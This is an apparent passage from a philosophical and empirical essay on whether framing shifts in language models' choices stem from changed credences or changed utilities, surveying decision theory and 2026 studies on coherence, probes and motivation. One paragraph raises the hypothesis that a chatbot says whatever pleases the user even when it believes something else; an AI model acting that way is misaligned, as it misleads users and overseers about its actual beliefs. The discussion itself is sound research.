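
### The general result

This works for any number of states and options. Suppose an agent has credences p and utilities u, and an option f leads to the outcome f(s) in state s. Now take any other credences q that are above zero wherever p is, and define new utilities that depend on the state:

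v(x, s) = (p(s) / q(s)) × u(x)

Multiplying both sides by q(s) shows that q(s) × v(x, s) = p(s) × u(x). The expected utility of every option is therefore the same with either pair:

Σ q(s) × v(f(s), s) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

An agent with credences q and utilities v makes the same choices as an agent with credences p and utilities u. In frame 1 of the example, p is 0.6 for a win and 0.4 for a loss, and q is 0.5 for each. The prize is worth 10 under u, so under v it is worth 0.6/0.5 × 10 = 12 after a win and 0.4/0.5 × 10 = 8 after a loss. The sure amount is worth 6 under v after a win and 4 after a loss, which still averages 5 under q.

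*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives this derivation, and Baccelli credits the economist Edi Karni, among others, with the same observation. The problem is older. Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one set of credences fits them, assuming utilities don't depend on the state. The mathematician Robert Aumann questioned that assumption in a letter to Savage, using the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill.

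In one of Baccelli's versions of the case, Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two are equally likely, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. He therefore prefers a bet on success to an equal bet on failure. His preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, but an observer who assumed money was worth the same to him either way would conclude that his credence in success was 2/3.

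Without that assumption, Baccelli argues, such preferences support only one firm conclusion about belief. An agent that cares what it will get if an event happens must give that event a probability above zero. We can't even conclude which of two events it considers more likely.

Savage replied that we should describe the outcomes more fully, as "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than "$50". Baccelli objects that the theory would then require people to have preferences about impossible options, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails.

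Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a different solution, which Baccelli prefers. They would ask Smith to compare imaginary lotteries with stated odds. In one, there is a 50% chance that the operation succeeds and he gets $100, and a 50% chance that it fails and he gets nothing. In the other, the odds are the same, but he gets the $100 only if the operation fails. His own opinion of the odds doesn't affect his choice, so if he prefers the first lottery, money must matter more to him when his wife lives. Once we know his utilities, we can infer his credences from his ordinary bets.

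The solution relies on preferences that Smith can't express by choosing. He also has to compare lotteries that give his wife different chances of survival, and nobody can offer him a choice between those chances. Some decision theorists have held that choices can reveal beliefs about an event only if the agent can influence it. Baccelli (2019) disputes this view in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

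Hypothetical questions are easier to put to a language model, since most of its choices in these experiments are already hypothetical. But a question about an imaginary lottery may act as another frame, so the values it reveals might not be the ones that guided the model's original choice.

### Belief and desire come as a pair

The action-based account of desire has the same problem because it defines what an agent wants by what its actions would achieve if its beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines belief in a parallel way, in a passage quoted in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, together with one's other beliefs, were true. Each definition relies on the other. From the same choices, we can infer that the prize is worth 10 to the model if we know its credence is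 0.6, or that its credence is 0.5 if we know the prize is worth 12. We therefore need to know one of the two numbers before we can use either definition.

Philosophers call this the *holism* of belief and desire. An action is evidence for combinations of the two, never for either alone. This is true even without numbers. A woman who opens an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off. Or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Both explanations account for her action equally well, but we dismiss the second because the attitudes are bizarre.

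### How interpreters break the tie

Dismissing it relies on *charity*, the principle that we should interpret others as broadly rational, with sensible beliefs and desires. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald built charity into interpretationism by requiring the hypothesis that explains a system's behaviour to describe the system as rational.

Interpreting a model charitably can favour either explanation of a framing shift. If the prompt gives the odds as 50% in both frames, a sensible model will believe them, so the difference probably lies in its desires. If the prompt leaves the odds open and one wording suggests better chances, a difference in belief is more likely. However, a rational agent wouldn't value the same outcome differently just because the wording changed, or ignore odds it had just read. When both explanations involve a mistake, a charitable interpreter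 can only look for the more understandable one.

Simplicity can't decide between the belief and desire explanations of a single gamble, because each changes one number. It can help when there are more choices to explain. Suppose 20 different prizes depend on the same event, and the gamble on each is worth a third less in frame 2. A fall in one credence from 0.6 to 0.4 would explain all 20 results. If instead the gambles on one prize were worth a third less whatever the event, a single change in desire would be the simpler explanation.

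Baccelli doubts that simplicity can justify assuming that utilities don't depend on the state. We might keep a simplifying assumption that fits the data imperfectly if our theory needed it. But here we can fit the choices perfectly with or without the assumption, and economists manage without it when they aren't trying to identify beliefs. Scientists do often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. That is a good reason to start with the simpler explanation, but weak evidence that it correctly describes how the agent chose.

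Interpreters also look at other behaviour. A model with a credence of 0.6 should report roughly that figure when asked, and a model that values the prize highly should work for it when no gamble is involved. But the report reveals the model's credence only if the model wants to report it accurately, and its effort reveals a desire for the prize only if it believes that working will help it get the prize.

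In their medical study, Yamin and colleagues fitted costs to a model's decisions. These costs changed when the prompt included the probability the model had reported. The model's priorities may have changed. But if a credence other than the reported one guided its original decisions, its priorities could have stayed the same while only the credence changed.

We can combine evidence from several prompts only if something stays the same across them. We usually assume this with people, but when a language model's choices change with the framing, that change is a reason to doubt it.

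### Should we assume that a model's desires are fixed?

When Janet goes to the fridge one day and to the shop the next, we assume that she still wants a mango and has learned there are none at home. This is usually a good guess, because what people know tends to change faster than what they like. A person also has the same body, memories and plans from one choice to the next.

A language model uses the same parameters in every conversation. Since those parameters also store what it has learned about the world, they give us no more reason to treat its desires as fixed than its beliefs.

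Some evidence supports the opposite assumption, that the information stays the same and the prompt changes the goal. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) discusses an experiment with questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models usually gave wrong answers, and large models did so more often than small ones. They became more truthful when the prompt began by describing the goals of whoever was answering. The paper treats this as modelling desires, in which the prompt specifies the agent whose beliefs and desires the model should simulate. If so, the models already had at least some of the correct information, and describing the goals led them to use it.

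These models predate ChatGPT. Developers have since trained chatbots to keep to the character of a helpful assistant, so the chatbots' goals may vary less with the prompt. Even the older result can be explained without a change in desires, since perhaps the models always aimed to continue the text in a likely way and the new prompt changed which continuation they expected.

Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that a chatbot's answers may vary because it says whatever serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, even when it believes something else. Only its beliefs about what the user would approve of need to differ between frames.

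If we may attribute any belief about the user to the model, a desire to please the user can explain any pattern of choices. To learn anything from this explanation, we would have to establish independently what the model expects users to like, and then use that to predict its choices.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether each conversation produces a different agent. An agent that plays chess with a user wants to win, while the agent that writes poetry for the same user the next day has no interest in chess. On this view, a model that gambles in one conversation and refuses in another is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. This is plausible for chess and poetry, because the user asked for different things. It is harder to believe that replacing "preserved" with "lost" creates a new agent, and the view doesn't explain why a model would reverse its choice within a single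 conversation.

The high correlations between GPT-4o's rankings make it reasonable to assume that its desires are fixed when outcomes are far apart in value. In the close calls that framing experiments usually involve, the assumption is mostly a habit carried over from how we interpret people. The evidence also doesn't show that we should hold the model's beliefs fixed instead.

### Is there a fact to discover?

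Someone who only wants to predict choices may not need to separate belief from desire. The values 6 and 4 determine which sure amounts the model will accept, whatever credences and utilities produce them. A developer who wants to change the model's choices needs to know which credences and utilities those are, though it isn't obvious that there is a fact about this.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts two views about credences in general. *Constructivists* think that credences are only a way of describing patterns in preferences, so for them the belief and desire explanations describe the same thing. *Realists* think that credences are psychologically real and help cause preferences, so for them the explanations describe different states of mind.

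A realist can accept that some changes in the numbers don't reflect a change in the agent's mental state. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that multiplying all of an agent's credences by ten is like measuring a table in inches instead of metres. But the belief explanation assigns credences of 0.6 and 0.4, while the desire explanation assigns 0.5 to each, and no change of scale can make unequal credences equal. On this view, the two explanations really differ, even if no choice could reveal the difference.

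Interpretationists look for the answer in behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald say a good explanation makes accurate predictions that are easy to derive and cover many circumstances we can specify in advance. We could say an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but we have no independent way of telling when it wants this. A person's desire for coffee, by contrast, helps us predict that she won't want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow.

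Explanations of this kind can still work when a model is somewhat inconsistent. Suppose a model reads that Lu is a professor of French history and then invents that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing that belief to the model may still be useful, since it helps predict that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would be useless. If its answers on every topic were that inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

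If the belief and desire explanations did equally well across all of a model's behaviour, an interpretationist would have no grounds for calling one true and the other false. They might still prefer the one that is easier to use. We are used to holding people's desires fixed, so we find it easier to make predictions with the belief explanation, which holds the model's desires fixed too. For an interpretationist, that is a legitimate advantage as long as the predictions are no worse.

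Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for representations. For example, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

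The evidence on dispositions is less decisive. Coding agents that break a task into parts, run tests and revise failed plans seem to pursue goals. But their users set those goals, and most of these agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. Their behaviour may also come from a mix of tendencies that training and instructions produced, rather than from a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein consider sensitivity to the prompt potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

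They are more hopeful about a view on which beliefs and desires are internal states with particular causal roles, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. On that view, we can tell whether the frame changes a belief or a desire in the gamble example if one internal state tracks the chance of winning, another tracks the value of the prize, and only one of them changes with the frame. But *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that such internal evidence is too fragile without evidence from behaviour. To call a state a credence, we have to know how it affects the model's choices, so we again face the problem of telling the two roles apart.

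Sceptics doubt that the answers reflect beliefs or desires at all. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post on the competition experiments by Zhou and Ackerman, reports that the models didn't work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly, and concludes that paired choices aren't evidence of human-like values.

Someone could also doubt that beliefs and desires explain a model's framing shifts, even if they explain its other behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald point out that we explain much of what people do by their beliefs and desires, but not their speech errors. A model's switch from the gamble to the sure amount could be a similar slip, caused by patterns in its training data. If so, neither a credence of 0.6 nor a prize worth 12 should help us predict what the model does elsewhere.

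## Which experiments could separate the two, and what have they found?

In the gamble example, a model's choices couldn't show whether it thought winning was more likely in frame 1 or valued the prize more there. Researchers can learn more by asking the model other questions, adding facts to the prompt or examining its activations. The table gives four such tests. If the belief explanation is right, the model's credence in winning is 0.6 in frame 1 and 0.4 in frame 2. If the desire explanation is right, the prize is worth 12 to it in frame 1 and 8 in frame 2.

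| Test | If the beliefs differ | If the desires differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the chance of winning in each frame | The model answers about 0.6 and 0.4 | It gives the same answer twice |
| State the chance of winning in both frames | The shift disappears | The shift remains |
| Give both descriptions and say that they are equivalent | The shift disappears | The shift may remain |
| Look for internal states that track the chance and the prize | The state for the chance changes | The state for the prize changes |

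If the frame affects only how the model answers, the first two tests will give the same results as they would if the frame changed its desires, because in neither case is the model missing a fact. To separate desire from a response bias, researchers would also have to change the answer format.

### Asking about the facts

If a model gives different odds in the two frames, its beliefs probably differ, though the wording may just have given it different information. Matching odds are harder to interpret, because a model might give the right odds when asked but not use them when it chooses, much as Lucille could recognize the name Gretl but not recall it.

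*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the probabilities that models report are the ones that guide their decisions. GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout reported the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to make a diagnosis. Suppose a model reports 30% for two groups of patients but diagnoses only one group. If a larger share of that group turns out to be ill, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out.

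The researchers found signs of this in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, but most of the gaps were small. When they added the model's decision to its reported probability, their error in predicting who was ill fell by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

This method doesn't require guessing what the model values, but it assumes that those values don't depend on how the patient is described. Yamin and colleagues point out that without this assumption, some utility function would fit any pattern of decisions. Researchers can't simply reuse the method in a framing experiment, because the dispute there is about whether the values depend on the description.

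The same study changed the framing of the factual question. One version told the model that it would be scored by squared error, which gives an honest probability the best expected score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answers to the two versions differed about as much as repeated answers to one version. Llama's answers differed more. The stronger models' reports were therefore stable under one mild change of framing, which did not alter the description of the patient.

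The timing of the probability question matters too. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so two conversations that begin with the same prompt can arrive at different beliefs. A researcher could avoid this problem by letting the model reason once in each frame, then splitting the conversation and asking for the odds in one branch and the choice in the other.

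Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, provide a way to score such answers. They divide the variation in a model's estimates into a share due to what the question asks, a share due to its wording, and a remainder due to the model's own uncertainty. For example, they asked models how long a delivery route would take, varying the number of stops and paraphrasing the question by translating it into other languages and back. In larger models, more of the variation came from what the question asked, but these models were also slightly more sensitive to wording.

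Researchers could ask a model for the odds of many gambles in both frames and score the answers this way. If wording explained almost none of the variation in the stated odds, but the model's choices still differed widely between frames, differing credences would be an unlikely cause. The exception is a close call, where a credence of 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the other could reverse the choice.

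Models may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even when X is false, but accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points when the prompt used "vaguely remember" instead of "believe". With "seriously doubt", models did 14 points better on false claims than on true ones.

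The models often checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, they answered correctly 25% of the time when their reasoning included a fact check, compared with 76% when it didn't. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four common ways of stating a belief, so they were able to do the task.

These questions concerned the user's beliefs, but a question about the model's own credence could cause similar confusion. A model asked how likely the gamble is to succeed could give its own estimate, the figure the prompt seems to suggest, or what a typical person would say. If several versions of the question produce the same difference between frames, that difference is more likely to reflect the model's credence.

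### Stating the disputed facts

A researcher could instead tell the model in both frames that the chance of winning is 0.5. The table shows how much the model should then value the gamble.

| Explanation | Value in frames 1 and 2 before | Value in frames 1 and 2 after |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs differ | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Desires differ | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Both differ | 6 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

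The original sure amount of 5 would now create ties that the model could break differently in each frame, so 4.5 and 5.5 are better amounts. If only the beliefs differed, the model will gamble at 4.5 and refuse at 5.5 in both frames. If only the desires differed, it will gamble at both amounts in frame 1 and at neither in frame 2. If both differed, its choice will differ between frames at 4.5 but not at 5.5.

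If a shift disappears when the odds are stated, that doesn't show what kind of belief was responsible. The model might have inferred something from the wording, or it might have already had the information but failed to use it, and stating the odds would help in either case.

The test also assumes that the model accepts the stated odds and uses them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared how models revise probabilities when a prompt introduces the same information with "Here is something else you learned" and with "Someone said that". When models gave several weighted estimates in one reply, the estimates tended to move closer together after the first phrase and further apart after the second. Researchers should therefore present the odds as established fact, since a model may discount them if they come from whoever is offering the gamble.

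Even when a model accepts the stated odds, stating them may change how much it values the prize as well as what it believes. The shift between framings could then disappear even though differing desires had caused it.

### Saying that two descriptions are equivalent

For the reserve fund, one prompt could say that the sure option preserves $200,000, which is the same outcome as losing $400,000, and the other could give the same two descriptions in reverse order. If the shift occurred because the model failed to connect the two descriptions, stating that they are equivalent should remove it.

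The desire explanation makes a weaker prediction. Bermúdez's Agamemnon knows that both descriptions fit the same act and is still torn, so a model like him might keep favouring whichever option the first description supports. But a model that sees both descriptions might also compromise between its two standards. So if the shift remains, that is good evidence against missing information, but its disappearance would fit either explanation.

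Telling the model that the two framings are equivalent also hints that the researcher is looking for consistency, and the model might answer consistently only because of that hint. Models do react to such hints. When a prompt named the framing experiment, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger framing effect, as if it were producing the expected result. Asking for only one choice in each conversation would help, because the model would have no earlier answer to match.

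A control condition could measure how far the model is going along with the prompt. The researcher would tell it that two descriptions are equivalent when they aren't, such as preserving $200,000 of the $600,000 and losing $450,000. If the model then treated them alike, it would be following the prompt instead of checking whether the descriptions match, and its consistency on the truly equivalent pair would be little evidence that it had recognized the equivalence itself.

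Among the framing experiments, Chandramouli and Gernand's cards come closest to this test, and they didn't remove GPT-4o-mini's shift. But a model can read two descriptions without registering that they describe the same outcome, and the cards didn't include that information.

### Measuring belief and choice in the same frames

Two studies from 2026 measured models' beliefs and decisions across several frames. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small models 200 cases, such as a student with poor grades who might drop out. The model could offer the student support or hold back. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, it should offer support whenever its credence that the student will drop out is at least

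100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091.

The experiment put each problem in eight frames, including insurance, betting and trading, all with the same threshold. The model first gave a probability based only on the evidence. In a new conversation, it was also told the options and costs, and gave a probability and a decision together. A difference between the two probabilities suggests that the decision problem affected the model's belief. A decision that conflicts with the probability in the same reply suggests that the model misapplied the costs.

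Without extra training, the models made both mistakes. When they answered without reasoning, the probabilities they gave moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions conflicted with the probability they had just given. When asked to reason, the more capable models, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions.

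The researchers next trained the models to keep their original probabilities and choose accordingly. Unfamiliar frames then increased the movement in probabilities by at most 0.02 in models trained to answer directly. Errors in applying the costs rose much more, to between 16% and 43% when training had included no frame of the same type. Unfamiliar subjects instead disturbed the probabilities but hardly affected how well the models applied the costs.

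So in these trained models, a new frame mostly affected the step from belief to choice. This is some evidence against the belief explanation, but it doesn't show that the frame changed the models' desires. The prompt supplied the costs, and a model that misapplies them may have misread them and so formed a mistaken belief about them.

Yamin and colleagues also found that models often fail to notice missing costs. In another test, they replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with irrelevant text, then asked the model what, if anything, was missing. Without training or reasoning, models answered correctly for only 11% to 43% of prompts. A model may therefore fill in a cost that the wording leaves unstated, and do so differently in each frame, without any sign of this in its reply.

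Smolin and Wilder took a more indirect approach. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for probabilities or decisions in 16 separate prompts. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief.

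Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was above a third. Others said that a missed case was twice as costly as a false alarm, or offered a bet at two to one. These are three frames for the same decision if the model cares only about the average payoff. In frame j, the fitted probability of acting was

logit P(act) = a_j + b_j × logit(z),

where logit means log-odds. The model is as likely to act as not when logit(z) equals −a_j / b_j, and the corresponding z is its threshold in that frame.

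In the most capable models, a single z predicted answers to other prompts well, and the thresholds were close to the instructed ones in every frame. Weaker models' thresholds varied between frames, and these models often needed a higher z to take a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models sometimes use the same belief across frames but convert it into decisions differently, and note that risk aversion could explain the caution about bets.

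But a change in belief could also produce the different thresholds. Suppose a model is instructed to bet whenever its credence is above one third, but bets only when z is above one half. It may require better odds for a bet than for other decisions. Or the betting frame may halve the odds it gives to the event, so that a credence of one half elsewhere becomes one third in the bet. The model would then be following the instructed threshold with a lower credence. Both explanations change a_j by the same amount, so the fitted equation can't distinguish them.

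The study is evidence against a frame raising the model's credence in some cases and lowering it in others. If that happened, a single number per case would predict the model's decisions poorly, but giving each case two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. The study could not detect a uniform change in credence, because the researchers asked for probabilities in separate prompts rather than inside the betting prompt.

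Both studies also told the model the payoffs. Neither measured how much the model itself valued the outcomes in each frame, so neither carried out the preference half of a joint test.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers could in principle use probes to read a model's credence and values without asking it anything. Mazeika and colleagues' probes predicted utilities, and other researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model treats a sentence as true. But it is hard to know when a representation found this way is a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

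The first is *accuracy*, meaning that the representation should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Accuracy alone is not enough, because many properties coincide with truth on simple test questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had classified common facts with more than 80% accuracy. The probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

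*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with each other. A model that believes Paris is in France should not also believe that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. We could not use a probe that works only for cities to learn what the model believes about a gamble.

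The fourth standard, *use*, requires the representation to guide what the model does. Researchers can test this by altering the model's activations. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry, and a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

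Requiring a probe's readings to be coherent can hide fragmented belief. If a probe finds a credence of 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under an equivalent one, a researcher might discard it for falling short of this standard, but a real difference in belief between frames would produce the same readings. One solution is to check the probe first on rewordings that don't affect the model's choices, and only then apply it to frames that do.

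Altering activations could also separate credence from value. In frame 2 of the belief explanation, the first gamble is worth 4, and a second gamble that pays the same prize when the first loses is worth 6. Raising the credence that the first gamble wins from 0.4 to 0.6 should raise its value to 6 and lower the second gamble's to 4. Raising the value of the prize should make both gambles more attractive. If altering one internal state has the first effect and altering another has the second, the two states plausibly play the roles of belief and desire.

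Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are for beliefs. A value probe would need similar standards, above all a test of whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Mazeika and colleagues' probes show only that the information is present. The truth and utility probes also come from separate experiments. To test a framing shift, researchers would have to run both kinds of probe on the same choice in two frames.

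Friedman and Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can do this without much more evidence from behaviour, partly because a probe might detect *acceptance* rather than belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Accepted claims can guide behaviour, fit together and concern any subject, so they could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief changes with the evidence, so a researcher has to vary the two separately and observe the model's behaviour to tell which one it has.

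The small models in the training study did badly by this measure. Their stated probabilities changed when the researchers added options and costs, even though the evidence stayed the same. Those probabilities behaved more like assumptions accepted for a purpose than like stable beliefs.

Friedman and Duede similarly argue that if each context brings out a different belief, a probe trained in one context may miss the others. They want researchers to vary the prompts, available tools, earlier conversation and training, and to use the results to decide what to look for inside the model.

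This is a good reason to start with behaviour, but as the gamble showed, choices alone can't separate credence from utility. Experiments that alter activations provide another kind of evidence, as long as we have first learned from behaviour what the altered states do.

### Preferences that should get stronger

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked whether a model that prefers one outcome to another keeps that preference when the preferred outcome is improved. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write weaker and stronger versions of each, producing seven-step ladders with the original in the middle. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. The design extends the small-improvement test from one improvement to six.

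The study covered 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. When shown two steps of the same ladder side by side, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, excluding a base model without chat training. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each, swapping the order in half of the runs.

This gives seven win rates for each ladder and outside statement. A better step should win at least as often as a worse one, so the curve should never fall. For example, a curve of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes, but it would fail if the fifth value were 0.48, because that is lower than the fourth. On average, only 59.5% of curves passed. The table shows the results for models tested both ways.

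| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. Size mattered less, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, narrowly beat GPT-5.4 even when GPT-5.4 used reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had claimed.

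A falling curve can amount to a cycle in which the model prefers step 5 to step 4 when it sees them together, but prefers step 4 to some outside statement and that statement to step 5. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1% of cases for the largest models. However, they drew their sets of three from a list of very different outcomes. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are much closer in value, which makes cycles easier to find.

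One objection is that the test is too strict, because a single small dip makes a whole curve fail. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8% chance of producing a dip, only about 60% of curves would pass. By contrast, seven different win rates in random order would pass once in 5,040 tries on average.

Ajayi and colleagues reply with looser measures. On average, the best-fitting curve without reversals explained 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77% of curves had a statistically significant trend. A step's position on its ladder also helped predict choices that were not used for fitting. They argue that the models clearly respond to the ladders but fail to put every step in order.

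The looser measures show that the models aren't choosing at random. But a fit of 93% suggests that most dips are small compared with the overall movement of the curve, which is the point of the objection. The researchers ran the comparisons at a temperature of 0, where a tiny difference in utility can decide nearly every answer, so even a large dip needn't mean a large change in how the model values the step.

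The test is also too lenient because a flat curve passes. If a model always prefers the outside statement, all seven win rates are zero and the curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its curves were notably flat, with only 58.0% showing a significant trend, the lowest share in the study. Part of its score may therefore reflect insensitivity to the steps.

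With reasoning, pass rates averaged 89% on life and species and 43% on religion. Without it, they were 68% and 40%. But religion had only one ladder, compared with four for life and species, so the gap may be due more to those few sentences than to the subjects.

These results can be read as the model failing to use information it has. The improvement from step 4 to step 5 is plain when the model sees both, but when it compares step 5 with an unrelated statement, it may not consider how step 5 differs from step 4. The wording of a better step might also suggest a drawback, such as a higher cost. The gains from reasoning fit this reading, because reasoning lets the model use more of what it knows when it chooses.

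They can also be read as a change of standard. A model might prefer a generous welfare programme to a modest one when it sees only those two, but rank them the other way round next to a statement about government debt. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, citing the low scores on religion and personal freedom. If this held up with more ladders, it would favour the desire reading, since people who disagree about religion often disagree about what is good.

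A version of the second test could help to distinguish the two readings. Each prompt would describe the whole ladder and say that nothing else changes from step to step. The dips should then mostly disappear if they come from unused information, but remain if they come from a change of standard. Ajayi and colleagues' prompts showed only the two options, so their results fit both readings. The dips are also not framing shifts in the strict sense, because each step is a different outcome rather than a new description of the same one.

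### Do the preferences motivate anything?

All of this assumes that the measured rankings reflect desires, and the competition experiment by Zhou and Ackerman gives reason to doubt that. The chance to fund a highly ranked outcome did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas a direct appeal for effort reliably improved it in 25.

The texts show the same contrast. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to do well, essays became about 17 words longer on average, with rarer words and deeper arguments, and incident reports became about 66 words longer. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference in any measured feature between entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. The judges are therefore unlikely to have missed extra effort by the models on high-ranked outcomes.

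If a ranking doesn't motivate a model, a change in that ranking under a different framing is weak evidence that the framing changed a desire. The ranking may be closer to an opinion about which outcome is better, and a change in that opinion would be a change in belief. Researchers could also use the first test here, asking the models in a separate branch how likely the sponsor is to pay.

The same method could test framing directly. Both prompts would say that the sponsor will fund the same programme, but one would describe it by the people it saves and the other by the people who will still die. If the quality of the model's writing differed between the two prompts, that would suggest that framing affects something that motivates the model. Zhou and Ackerman changed which outcome the sponsor would fund, so they did not test whether describing the same outcome differently has this effect.
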